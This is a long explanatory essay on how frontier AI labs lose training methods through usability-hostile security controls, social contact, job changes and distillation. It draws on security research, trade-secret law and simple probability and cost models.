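Anne Adams and Angela Sasse of University College London published an early study of passwords, *Users Are Not the Enemy*, in 1999. They collected 139 questionnaires and interviewed 30 people at two companies. About half of the respondents wrote their passwords down. Many had to remember several passwords and change them often, and some found individual passwords poorly suited to group work. Security departments had told them little about actual threats, so they guessed which information was sensitive. Adams and Sasse concluded that the systems had caused much of the careless behaviour.

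The same thing could easily happen at an AI lab. Suppose an engineer needs a file and approval takes a day. A colleague who already has access can paste the contents into a chat channel in ten seconds. The work gets done, but the contents are now also in a channel where the file's access rule doesn't apply.

Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham gave a fuller explanation in *The Compliance Budget* (2008), based on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies. They argued that people weigh the effort of following a rule against its benefits to themselves and their employer, and will tolerate only so much inconvenience. Each rule uses up some of that tolerance, and once it runs out, people start to evade rules, including the important ones. A pointless control can therefore do harm even if it takes little time. Engineers who have to click through a warning every time they open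 a harmless file may no longer be willing to keep research notes out of chat when their lab asks them to.

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users are often right to ignore security advice. One of his examples was the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing, in which a criminal imitates a trusted site to steal passwords. If 180 million American internet users each spent a minute a day on this, and their time was worth twice the minimum wage, the cost would be about $15.9 billion a year. That is around 265 times the direct losses from phishing, which he put at about $60 million.

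None of these studies looked at AI labs, and Herley's calculation could give the opposite result there, because a single theft might harm a lab far more than losing a minute of each engineer's day. A lab can also order its staff to follow a rule, which nobody can do with the general public. Even so, the engineer spends the time while the company gets most of the protection. If the engineer's manager judges results by the number of experiments completed, evading the rule may still be the sensible choice for the engineer.

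### What 15 minutes a day costs

The company faces a similar calculation. Suppose a lab with 1,000 engineers introduces a control that takes each of them 15 minutes a day, perhaps in extra logins and waits for approval. That is 3.1 per cent of an eight-hour day, or the work of about 31 full-time posts across the lab. If each post costs $1 million a year, counting pay, shares and overheads, the control costs about $31 million a year.

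Now suppose that a serious theft would cost the lab $1 billion. Each percentage point the control takes off the yearly chance of theft is worth $10 million, so the control pays for itself only if it cuts that chance by at least 3.1 percentage points. If the chance starts at 20 per cent, the control has to remove about a sixth of it. If it starts at 2 per cent, even a control that prevented every theft would cost more than it saves.

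All of these inputs are invented. In practice, the chance of theft is the hardest to estimate. Managers can see the lost time in every project schedule, but they can't see the risk fall from 10 per cent a year to 7 per cent, which means about one theft every 14 years instead of one every 10. Some thefts would also go unnoticed. A manager who sees time lost every week and may never see the benefit will tend to postpone the control.

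A security control is less worthwhile when some engineers evade it. If 5 per cent of a lab's 1,000 engineers find a way around the control, the lab still bears nearly all of the inconvenience, while an attacker has 50 unprotected accounts to choose from.

### Competition and losses that fall on others

Competition makes delay more expensive. If research slowed in proportion to the lost time, a loss of 3.1 per cent would delay it by about 11 days a year. If releasing a model 11 days late costs the lab $50 million in sales, the control costs $81 million a year in total and has to cut the chance of theft by 8.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. The real delay could be shorter, because experiments often wait for computers rather than people. But a lab that believes it is in a close race may consider even one day's delay important.

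Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. Another former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that executives probably know how exposed they are. He guessed that they expect at most a mild government penalty for poor security, but would lose power and the chance of glory if they fell behind. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking, and Harris and Harris note that not everyone shares his view.

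If every lab adopted the same control at once, they would all slow down by a similar amount and none would lose its place. That would remove most of the $50 million from the calculation. A lab that acts alone could fall behind, so each may wait for the others even if all of them would prefer to be more secure.

The other distortion is that a lab bears only part of the loss from a theft. A stolen model or method might help someone attack computer systems or strengthen a hostile state, and most of that harm would fall on other people. Suppose a theft costs the lab $1 billion and everyone else $4 billion, and the $31 million control would cut the yearly chance of theft by 2 percentage points. The lab declines the control because that reduction is worth only $20 million to it, although it is worth $100 million when everyone's losses are counted. Counting all those losses, the control would be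 worth having if it cut the chance by just over 0.6 percentage points.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The size of the externality from a stolen method is very uncertain, and it could be small if the method soon became public anyway. But if it is above zero, a lab that acts purely in its own interest will spend too little on security, even if its managers estimate every risk correctly.

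### Can a control cost almost nothing?

The calculation above assumes a clumsy control, but many controls are much less trouble. A security key is a small device that an engineer touches to log in, and it resists phishing far better than a password does. Ten touches a day at three seconds each take 30 seconds, which adds up to about one full-time job across the same 1,000 engineers. The keys pay for themselves if they cut the chance of a $1 billion loss by a tenth of a percentage point. A lab that considers this too expensive would have to think that theft is very unlikely or that the keys are nearly useless.

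Least privilege is harder to make convenient. A lab can start by recording what access each engineer uses and withdrawing the rest. This removes old permissions with little disruption, but people keep access to everything their current way of working requires, which may be most of the lab's secrets. For example, a researcher who diagnoses failed training runs by reading through the whole codebase needs access to all of it. To reduce that access, the lab has to change how researchers diagnose failures, perhaps with a tool that shows them the error and only the relevant lines of code. RAND takes the same approach in proposing that researchers send questions to a model on a guarded server without ever holding its weights.

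Such tools take skilled people to build. Suppose 20 engineers spend a year on one, at a cost of $20 million, and it reduces the daily burden of a control from 15 minutes to 2. That frees the equivalent of about 27 posts, so the tool pays for itself in roughly nine months. From then on, the control needs to cut the yearly chance of theft by only 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. But only a lab that would otherwise have imposed the 15-minute version makes this saving. A lab with no control would spend $20 million and add two minutes of inconvenience a day.

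Harris and Harris want the private sector to develop "convenience tooling" for highly secure AI research, with support and possibly subsidies from the US government. A subsidy would make sense if the public bears much of the loss from a theft. They say that workable prototypes could be ready within 12 months, but they give no public details that would let others judge the estimate.

AI may make part of this work easier. People rarely write very detailed permission rules because discovering everything a program needs is tedious. An AI agent could test a program repeatedly and draft the rules. But the agent would itself be an attractive target, because anyone who controlled it could grant themselves access to anything. A lab would still have to persuade its engineers to change familiar habits, and some might prefer to move to a rival that asks less of them.

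Labs can restrict access to sensitive work, but some employees still need it. Avakian told Plumb that code with different security needs may belong in separate repositories, and OpenAI says it already separates much of its most sensitive work. Even with this separation, the engineers who apply a training method have to understand it, and they still know it when they leave the office.

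## How do methods leak through parties, friendships and job changes?

OpenAI and Anthropic have their head offices in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs within about an hour's drive. Researchers at these companies often know each other from graduate school or an earlier job, and some are housemates or couples. When the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed, as a possible conflict of interest, that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff, and a similar household today could easily include people from two or three rival labs.

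Conferences bring together researchers from across the field. More than 20,000 went to San Diego in December 2025 for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Nobody is talking about a bubble* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that the hallway talk was about how AI systems work and how to make them work better. *Google's rise, RL mania, and a party boat*, an article in the newsletter Sources, reported that labs also go there to recruit and described the party scene as "completely out of hand". The newsletter's writer had missed the conference and asked engineers, researchers and founders what people there were talking about. One theme was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. None of that was secret, but it shows how much an outsider can learn about the direction of research by asking around.

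### Leaks that nobody intends

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and architecture from the technical report. That June, the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, then an engineer at Meta, replied publicly that he "might have heard the same", and guessed that people passed such information around without saying it aloud. OpenAI has not confirmed the figures, and neither man said where he had heard them. If the figures were right, the outline of GPT-4's design was circulating among competitors' staff within about three months of its release.

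A leak can be much smaller than that and still be useful. Suppose a rival lab has eight plausible ideas for fixing a problem, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. If the lab tests them in random order, it needs 4.5 months on average to find the one that works. Then one of its researchers asks a friend at another lab about one of the ideas, and the friend says they gave up on it last year. That leaves seven ideas and an average of four months, so hearing about one failure has saved the rival two weeks on average.

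Several people can together reveal a method that none of them has described. Suppose an outsider has eight ideas about what the method might be, and three engineers each answer a question that rules out half of the remaining ideas. Only one idea is left, yet each engineer could honestly deny having leaked it. Real answers are rarely so informative, and somebody has to collect them and notice that they fit together. A group of friends who all work on similar problems may do this without trying.

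Refusing to answer can also reveal information. A researcher who talks freely about five topics but changes the subject at the sixth has shown which one matters. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

Talks and posts reach more people than conversations do. A conference slide may include a graph that should have been left out, or a job advertisement may name the technique a new team will work on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that drafts of talks, papers and grant applications may describe a method even if the final version does not. They also note that researchers may not know which technical details their employer wants to protect. It is easy to disclose such details by mistake in a field that published most of its important results until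 a few years ago.

### How common is it?

The best-known complaint comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024. Two months later, in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he alleged that researchers were chattering about their work at San Francisco parties. He said the labs compared their security with that of "random tech startups" when they should have compared it with that of national defence projects. He thought protecting methods was more urgent than protecting weights, because labs were already developing the methods that would matter for much more capable systems.

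Aschenbrenner had worked inside a frontier lab, so he was in a position to know, but his charge about parties was general. He was also in a dispute with his former employer and arguing for a government-led AI project. According to Harris and Harris, he had written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security before the company dismissed him for allegedly leaking sensitive information. He later said in an interview that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. If his account is accurate, he and OpenAI disagreed about whether the document contained a secret.

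In a similar dispute that became public in October 2026, OpenAI said that three employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the three worked on safety and had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation. If so, the disclosure was deliberate, unlike a slip at a party. But a lab that tries to stop careless talk may also silence people who think the public ought to know something. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

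Harris and Harris also write that, for anyone who knows the right people, Silicon Valley gossip is "a surprisingly reliable source of information" about what frontier labs will do next. In 2020, conversations with friends at OpenAI helped persuade them to start working on AI and national security. But someone can know what a lab will do next without knowing how to do it. People also remember the rumours that came true better than the ones that didn't.

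Dylan Patel, who runs the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, made a related claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in February 2025. He said that code and data are hard to steal but ideas are easy, and that companies hire from their rivals partly to get ideas. In March, Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, was asking for more government help against espionage when he told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that there were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". His remark was about how small and valuable a secret can be, and doesn't address how often secrets leak.

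The most systematic source is the RAND workshop of May 2025. Its 20 participants consistently ranked approaches that work through people as the most serious threat to methods. They also said the transformer could have leaked at a party, but this was a judgement about what is possible and doesn't show how often leaks happen.

No public study has measured how often methods leak in conversation. Such leaks very likely happen, since people with different interests give similar accounts of them and the GPT-4 rumour looks like an example. But this evidence doesn't show whether a typical lab loses one important method a year this way or twenty.

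### When the conversation is deliberate

Elicitation means drawing secrets out of someone through seemingly ordinary conversation. The questioner hides the purpose, and the other person may never realize what happened. An FBI leaflet describes several techniques, most of which rely on good manners or professional pride. One is to say something wrong so that an expert will correct it. Another, called bracketing, is to offer a high and a low figure so that the other person supplies a more exact one. At a conference, someone might remark that a particular kind of training run must need between 10,000 and 50,000 chips. An engineer who replies "closer to the bottom of that" has narrowed the range considerably.

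Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give several reasons why AI researchers are easy targets. The field values open discussion, so a technical question from a stranger seems normal. AI systems are also complicated enough that there is always a plausible reason to ask about them. Dinners and receptions make people less cautious, and technical forums and chat groups let someone in another country approach them the same way.

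Intelligence services have also used much slower approaches, such as romantic and sexual relationships, to get information and keep access to the people who have it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the small social world of frontier AI makes this easier, because an agent can follow a particular researcher or turn up at events where researchers gather.

OpenAI now warns its staff about sexual approaches by spies, according to dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026), a German wire story that cites a newspaper report. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, adds that OpenAI's security briefings included a historical case in which Russian intelligence sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried other women, and then men. Labs also tell staff to use privacy screens on public transport, to be careful about wearing company-branded clothing,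 and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them. The Korea Daily misspelled the name of the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, so its smaller details may not be exact. The two stories may rely on the same newspaper article.

These warnings reflect what the labs fear, but none of the known thefts and leaks from frontier labs involves a proven seduction. A job offer may be a more common approach, as in the alleged Saudi attempt to recruit Abdulrahman Alfozan, and it has the advantage of seeming ordinary.

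An adversary can also try to get its own person hired. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in a 2026 securities filing that job applicants using false identities had targeted it and would probably continue to. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff.

### Why rivals' engineers help each other

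Most exchanges of information between engineers at rival firms involve no spying and may benefit both employers. In *Cooperation between rivals* (1987), Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied these exchanges among American steel minimills, small plants that make steel mainly from scrap.

An engineer with a production problem could spend months solving it or telephone someone who had probably solved it already, often an employee of a competitor with similar equipment. In *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), von Hippel asked whether such people would reveal their firms' know-how, and found that in this industry the answer was "quite uniformly yes". They traded without contracts or formal accounts, but the engineer who took the call considered whether the information was vital to the firm and whether the caller was likely to return the favour.

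Von Hippel's 1986 working paper, *Cooperation Between Competing Firms*, analysed these trades as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Suppose two firms each know one trick. A firm gains $3 million a year from each trick it uses, plus another $1 million if its rival doesn't have that trick.

| What happens | Firm A gains | Firm B gains |
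|---|---|---|
| Neither tells | $4 million | $4 million |
| Both tell | $6 million | $6 million |
| Only A tells | $3 million | $7 million |

In a single exchange, each firm does best if its engineer listens and says nothing. But engineers in the same industry meet repeatedly, and one who never returns a favour soon stops getting any, so over time both firms are better off if their engineers trade information.

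The result depends on how much it is worth to be the only firm with the trick. If exclusivity is worth an extra $5 million instead of $1 million, each firm gains $8 million when neither tells and $6 million when both do. With these payoffs, trading stops being worthwhile once exclusivity is worth more than the $3 million that the trick brings in even when shared.

Both kinds of know-how exist at an AI lab. A way around a fault in a widely used software package resembles the minimill tricks, and a lab probably gains if its engineers trade such things. A training method that puts the lab six months ahead is worth far more while nobody else has it. But the engineer decides what to share, often within seconds and over a drink. The engineer gets the friend's gratitude, later help or perhaps a reputation that leads to a better job, while the employer bears the loss. Von Hippel's engineers seem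 to have judged well what was vital to their firms. That judgment is much harder in AI research, because a remark about a failed experiment may matter more than a page of code.

Later work on a newer industry than steel points the same way. In *Knowledge Flows through Informal Contacts in Industrial Clusters*, Dahl and Pedersen surveyed engineers at wireless communication firms in northern Denmark and found that the engineers shared valuable knowledge with informal contacts at other firms. This evidence is also self-reported, and engineers may be more willing to admit to receiving a useful tip than to giving one away.

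### Job changes and California law

A person who changes jobs takes far more knowledge to a rival than anyone could pass on at a party. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later for Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. Such moves are unremarkable in California. When Meta hired several OpenAI researchers in the summer of 2025, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He was describing the loss of colleagues, whom Meta had hired legally.

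AnnaLee Saxenian argued in *Regional Advantage* (1994) that this mobility was one of Silicon Valley's strengths. She compared the region with the Route 128 area around Boston, another electronics centre that fell behind in the 1980s. Boston's large firms kept their work in-house and expected loyalty. In Silicon Valley, engineers changed jobs often, stayed in touch with former colleagues and discussed technical problems with them in bars, so good ideas spread quickly through the region.

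Saxenian attributed much of the difference to culture. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, proposed a legal cause in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). In a non-compete agreement, an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some period after leaving a job. Massachusetts courts enforced these agreements if they were reasonable. California has treated them as void since 1872, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business.

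Gilson's argument depends on how hard it is to prove that someone used a secret. An employer can enforce a non-compete just by showing where its former engineer now works. To win a trade-secret case, it has to identify the secret and show that the engineer took or used it, which is slow, expensive and uncertain. Where courts won't enforce non-competes, much of what engineers know therefore goes with them to their next employer. Each firm would like to keep its own staff, but it also gains from hiring other firms' staff. Gilson thought the gain to the region outweighed the loss to individual firms.

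Two regions are a small sample, and they differed in many other ways. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of the argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006) and found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates were similarly high in other Californian computer clusters, which suggests that state law plays some part. But outside the computer industry, Californians moved no more often than other Americans, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

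Job changes can make a region more inventive but also make secrets harder to keep. The firms Gilson described lost ideas to neighbours and gained others in return. A lab gets nothing back if its method reaches a foreign state, and California's rule doesn't distinguish between a new employer across the street and one abroad.

Employers in other places can delay job moves for longer. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some staff in Britain to non-compete clauses of up to a year. After a year, much of what they know may be obsolete. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, although others may stay valuable for years.

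### What a researcher may carry in memory

California employers can still use trade-secret law. Federal and state statutes require that the owner take reasonable precautions, which were at issue in Linwei Ding's trial, and that the information be valuable because others don't know it. A lab can also hold former staff to a confidentiality agreement, as long as the agreement isn't so broad that it works as a non-compete. Trade-secret law does not protect a method from someone who discovers it independently or works it out by studying a product.

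A departing researcher may use general skill and experience at the next job, but may not use the old employer's secrets. Copying no files is not a complete defence, since most American courts treat a secret that someone has memorised in the same way as one that they have copied. In AI research the line can be hard to find:

- Knowing how to tell why a large training run has failed is mostly general skill, even if the researcher learned it at one lab.
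- The exact proportions of data in a particular model's training are much more likely to be a secret.
- Knowing that the old lab spent six months on an idea that failed could also be a secret. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, says that the definition covers costly research showing that a process won't work.

Knowledge of which experiments failed is almost impossible to police. A recruit can't forget a former employer's results, and the new employer may notice only that the recruit shows little interest in a proposed experiment. Someone determined to obey the law might have to stay silent while colleagues waste six months on an experiment that has already failed elsewhere.

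Some courts have dealt with this by keeping people out of the new job. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a PepsiCo manager from starting work at Quaker Oats for several months, on the grounds that he could hardly do the job without relying on PepsiCo's plans. Lawyers call this reasoning inevitable disclosure. A California appeals court rejected it in 2002. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also forbids judges to restrict someone's employment merely because of what they know.

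An employer in California usually needs evidence that a former employee took something, such as the file transfers that xAI alleged against Xuechen Li. Apple also sued over hardware engineers and designers who had moved to OpenAI, accusing them of stealing trade secrets when they left, according to Palazzolo in *The Hottest Research Papers From the International Conference on Machine Learning*. A researcher who takes no files and sends no messages about the old work, but uses what they learned to make better decisions at the new lab, leaves almost no evidence for a lawsuit.

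Job changes can take many people who know a method to rival labs. If 200 people at a lab know a method, 15 per cent of them leave each year, and half of those go to competitors, then 15 people who know the method join rival labs every year. Most of them may keep the details secret, but they all know that the method works.

### The odds when many people know

Even if nobody changes jobs, a secret becomes much harder to keep as more people learn it. Suppose 200 people know a method, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance a year of disclosing it to an outsider. The chance that all 200 keep quiet for a year is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent, so the method has about an 87 per cent chance of leaking. If only 20 people know it, that chance falls to about 18 per cent.

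If *n* people each have an independent yearly chance *p* of disclosing a method, the probability that it leaks within a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured.

| People who know the method | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Making people ten times more careful reduces the risk about as much as telling a tenth as many people. A lab that wants to keep the yearly risk below 10 per cent can tell 10 people if *p* is 1 per cent, or about 100 if it is 0.1 per cent. The risk also depends on how long the method stays useful. If *p* is 1 per cent a year and the method will be obsolete in six months, the chance that at least one of 200 people discloses it before then is 63 per cent.

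Treating leaks as independent is a simplification, because people at the same lab share managers, habits and friends. Suppose a lab is equally likely to have a careful culture, in which each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, or a careless one, in which each has a 1.9 per cent chance. The probability of at least one leak is then 18 per cent in the careful lab and 98 per cent in the careless one. The average is 58 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if everyone's chance were 1 per cent. Clustering therefore makes a year with any leak less likely, but years with a leak tend to have several.

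The calculation also treats a disclosure as all or nothing. Some disclosures reach a person who doesn't understand or care about them, which makes 87 per cent too high. Fragments have the opposite effect, since a rival may be able to combine them into a method that no single person disclosed. A determined spy with only 20 people to choose from can also spend ten times as much effort on each, which would change the result.

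People also differ a great deal in how much they talk. Suppose that 10 of the 200 each have an 18.1 per cent chance of disclosing the method in a year, and the other 190 each have a 0.1 per cent chance. The average is again 1 per cent, and the method has an 89 per cent chance of leaking that year. If the lab cuts the list to 20 people but keeps all 10 talkers, the chance falls only to 87 per cent. If it instead removes those 10 and keeps the other 190, the chance falls to 17 per cent. Labs can't easily tell who the talkers are, and the senior researchers who most need to know a method often give talks, travel to conferences and receive the most job offers.

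## How much does a leaked method help whoever receives it?

A rival that learns a method still has to build something with it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at once. But the stolen model soon falls behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while better methods have made each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Together, these increase effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for the quality of the methods, about 15-fold a year. On those figures, a stolen model has 1/15 of the effective compute of the newest models after one year and 1/225 after two. The thief can train it further, but would be starting from an increasingly outdated model.

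A method can improve every model that the recipient trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival that had obtained this method before its inventors published it could have made each of its later language models much more useful, even without obtaining a model.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less computing it takes to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, took 44 times fewer arithmetic operations in 2019, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the improvement had been about threefold a year since 2012. Hardware improves much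 more slowly. The computing power a dollar buys multiplies by about 1.3 each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

A newer estimate is that better training recipes produce a gain of about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests to place the models on a single scale of capability. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with computing power alone, since models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. They credited the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better recipes. The central estimate of sixfold is very uncertain, because the three families gave figures of about 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range ran from 1 to 50.

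Anthropic's recent statements also attribute most progress to methods. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had generally assumed, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

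Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Kaplan's data on three versions of Claude Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability. Kaplan used the comparison to show how much reinforcement learning, a later stage, can add. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so better methods may explain only part of the difference.

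The pace may have risen since these estimates were made. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That rate includes all causes of improvement, including extra computing power.

### What a lead is worth

If better methods cut the training compute needed for a given result by a factor of *g* each year, a lab whose methods are *m* months ahead needs *g*^(*m*/12) times less compute than its rival for the same result. A leak of everything the lab learned in those months would help the rival as much as multiplying its training compute by that factor.

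| Lead in methods | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 6 times |

At *g* = 6, a rival without the leak would have to spend $1.2 billion on computing to match a training run that cost the leader $500 million. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, however, 2.4 times the compute adds only about 0.15 points, and the best models gained about 0.55 points a year. Six months of leaked methods would therefore move the rival forward by a little over three months of overall progress. The rest of the frontier's progress came from larger training runs, which a leak can't provide.

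The formula gives an upper bound because it assumes that everything leaks, while most leaks involve one method or part of one. If a six-month lead consists of 12 equally valuable methods, learning one of them helps about as much as having 8 per cent more compute at *g* = 6, or 5 per cent more at *g* = 3.

The calculation also assumes that the rival can use the methods immediately. A rival that needs three months to get them working would have made three months of progress on its own in that time, so the gain at *g* = 6 falls from 2.4 times to 1.6 times. The Llama comparison counts better training data as part of the recipe, but a description of a method doesn't include the data.

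An unusually important discovery can still be worth more than the average for its period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A rival that lacked only that advance would have been further behind than its lag in months suggests.

### What the recipient still needs

Better methods multiply whatever computing power the recipient has. At *g* = 6, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power and methods six months behind has about 4 per cent of the leader's effective compute. Obtaining every missing method would raise that to 10 per cent.

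Small recipients may gain even less than this, because some methods do little at small scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example using mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. In his example, the design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test how strongly real gains depend on scale.

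Labs also need computing power to run the experiments that show which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers and computing power each limit how useful the other is. A leaked result can save a poorer rival from running the experiments, although having less computing power would seem to make the leak less valuable to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run for its V3 model, a figure that excludes earlier research and trial runs. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. If finding a method that works costs far more than the final run, a leak most helps a rival that can afford one large run but not hundreds of failed experiments.

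Stolen methods are also hard to use without skilled staff, because much of what engineers know is tacit, meaning they can do it but have never written it down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that none succeeded from written instructions alone. All the successful builders had been in touch with someone who had already made one work.

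Software is easier to copy than a laser, since stolen code may run exactly as it did before. But a training pipeline depends on the lab's own machines and internal tools, and the people who built it know which warnings they can ignore. Tacit knowledge therefore gives a lab some protection if a document is stolen, but much less if a rival hires someone who wrote it.

A recipient that can't use a method may still pass it on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the recipient could sell it to someone with more chips and better engineers.

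### Learning from a rival's answers

A rival can also catch up by distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

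According to the agencies, the companies got round regional restrictions through intermediaries known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They spread their requests over several providers so that none would see the whole pattern. In some requests, they tried to extract the model's step-by-step reasoning as well as its final answers. The agencies say that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that it has considerably shortened their development times.

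A rival can use distillation to copy what a model does. It needs only an account with access to the model, not a source inside the lab, but it has to wait until the model is available and repeat the work when a better one appears. A stolen method shows how the developer made the model. A company that understands the training method can try to improve on it and perhaps overtake the lab that invented it.

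Distillation and leaks also require different defences. Against distillation, the agencies advise labs to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence with other companies and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. These measures would not stop an engineer from explaining a training method to a friend, and compartmentalisation inside the lab would not stop a customer from collecting the model's answers. But distillation reduces the value of some leaks, because a company that can already copy a skill from a rival's answers has less need to know how the rival taught it.

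### Leak, distillation or rediscovery?

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but it did not publish the details of the training and hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download, along with a paper on how it had trained the model.

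DeepSeek may have worked the method out for itself. Every competitor could learn from the release of o1 that the approach worked and roughly where to look. DeepSeek's paper described two approaches that had failed, as one would expect if its researchers had run their own experiments. There is no public evidence that anyone leaked OpenAI's method, but a hint passed on in conversation would not have left any.

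The agencies say that DeepSeek used distilled data to train R1, which offers another explanation. Their list of the models DeepSeek drew on doesn't settle whether it did. Most of those models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list also includes the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not o1. DeepSeek could have combined some distilled data with its own training method.

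The short interval is weak evidence of a leak. Suppose an observer starts by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the method leaked. Suppose also that a strong rival matches such a model within four months 80 per cent of the time with a leak and 60 per cent of the time without one. After seeing the match, the observer should raise the chance of a leak only to 25 per cent. An odd setting or a mistake that appeared in both companies' code would be much better evidence, but neither company can normally inspect the other's code.

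If rivals would have needed only four months to find the method themselves, a leak on the first day would have saved them at most four months. By the formula, an average four-month lead is equivalent to having 1.4 times the compute at *g* = 3 and 1.8 times at *g* = 6. Reasoning models were unusually easy to notice from outside, however. A training trick that leaves no trace in the product might stay exclusive for much longer, and outsiders would have no release date from which to measure the lead.

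### The case for openness

Secrecy slows research for everyone else. If five labs each spend $10 million finding the same result, the last four spend $40 million on something the first could have told them. University researchers may never be able to afford the experiment. Secrecy can also concentrate power, because a company or government that alone has the best methods faces fewer competitors and fewer outsiders able to judge its claims.

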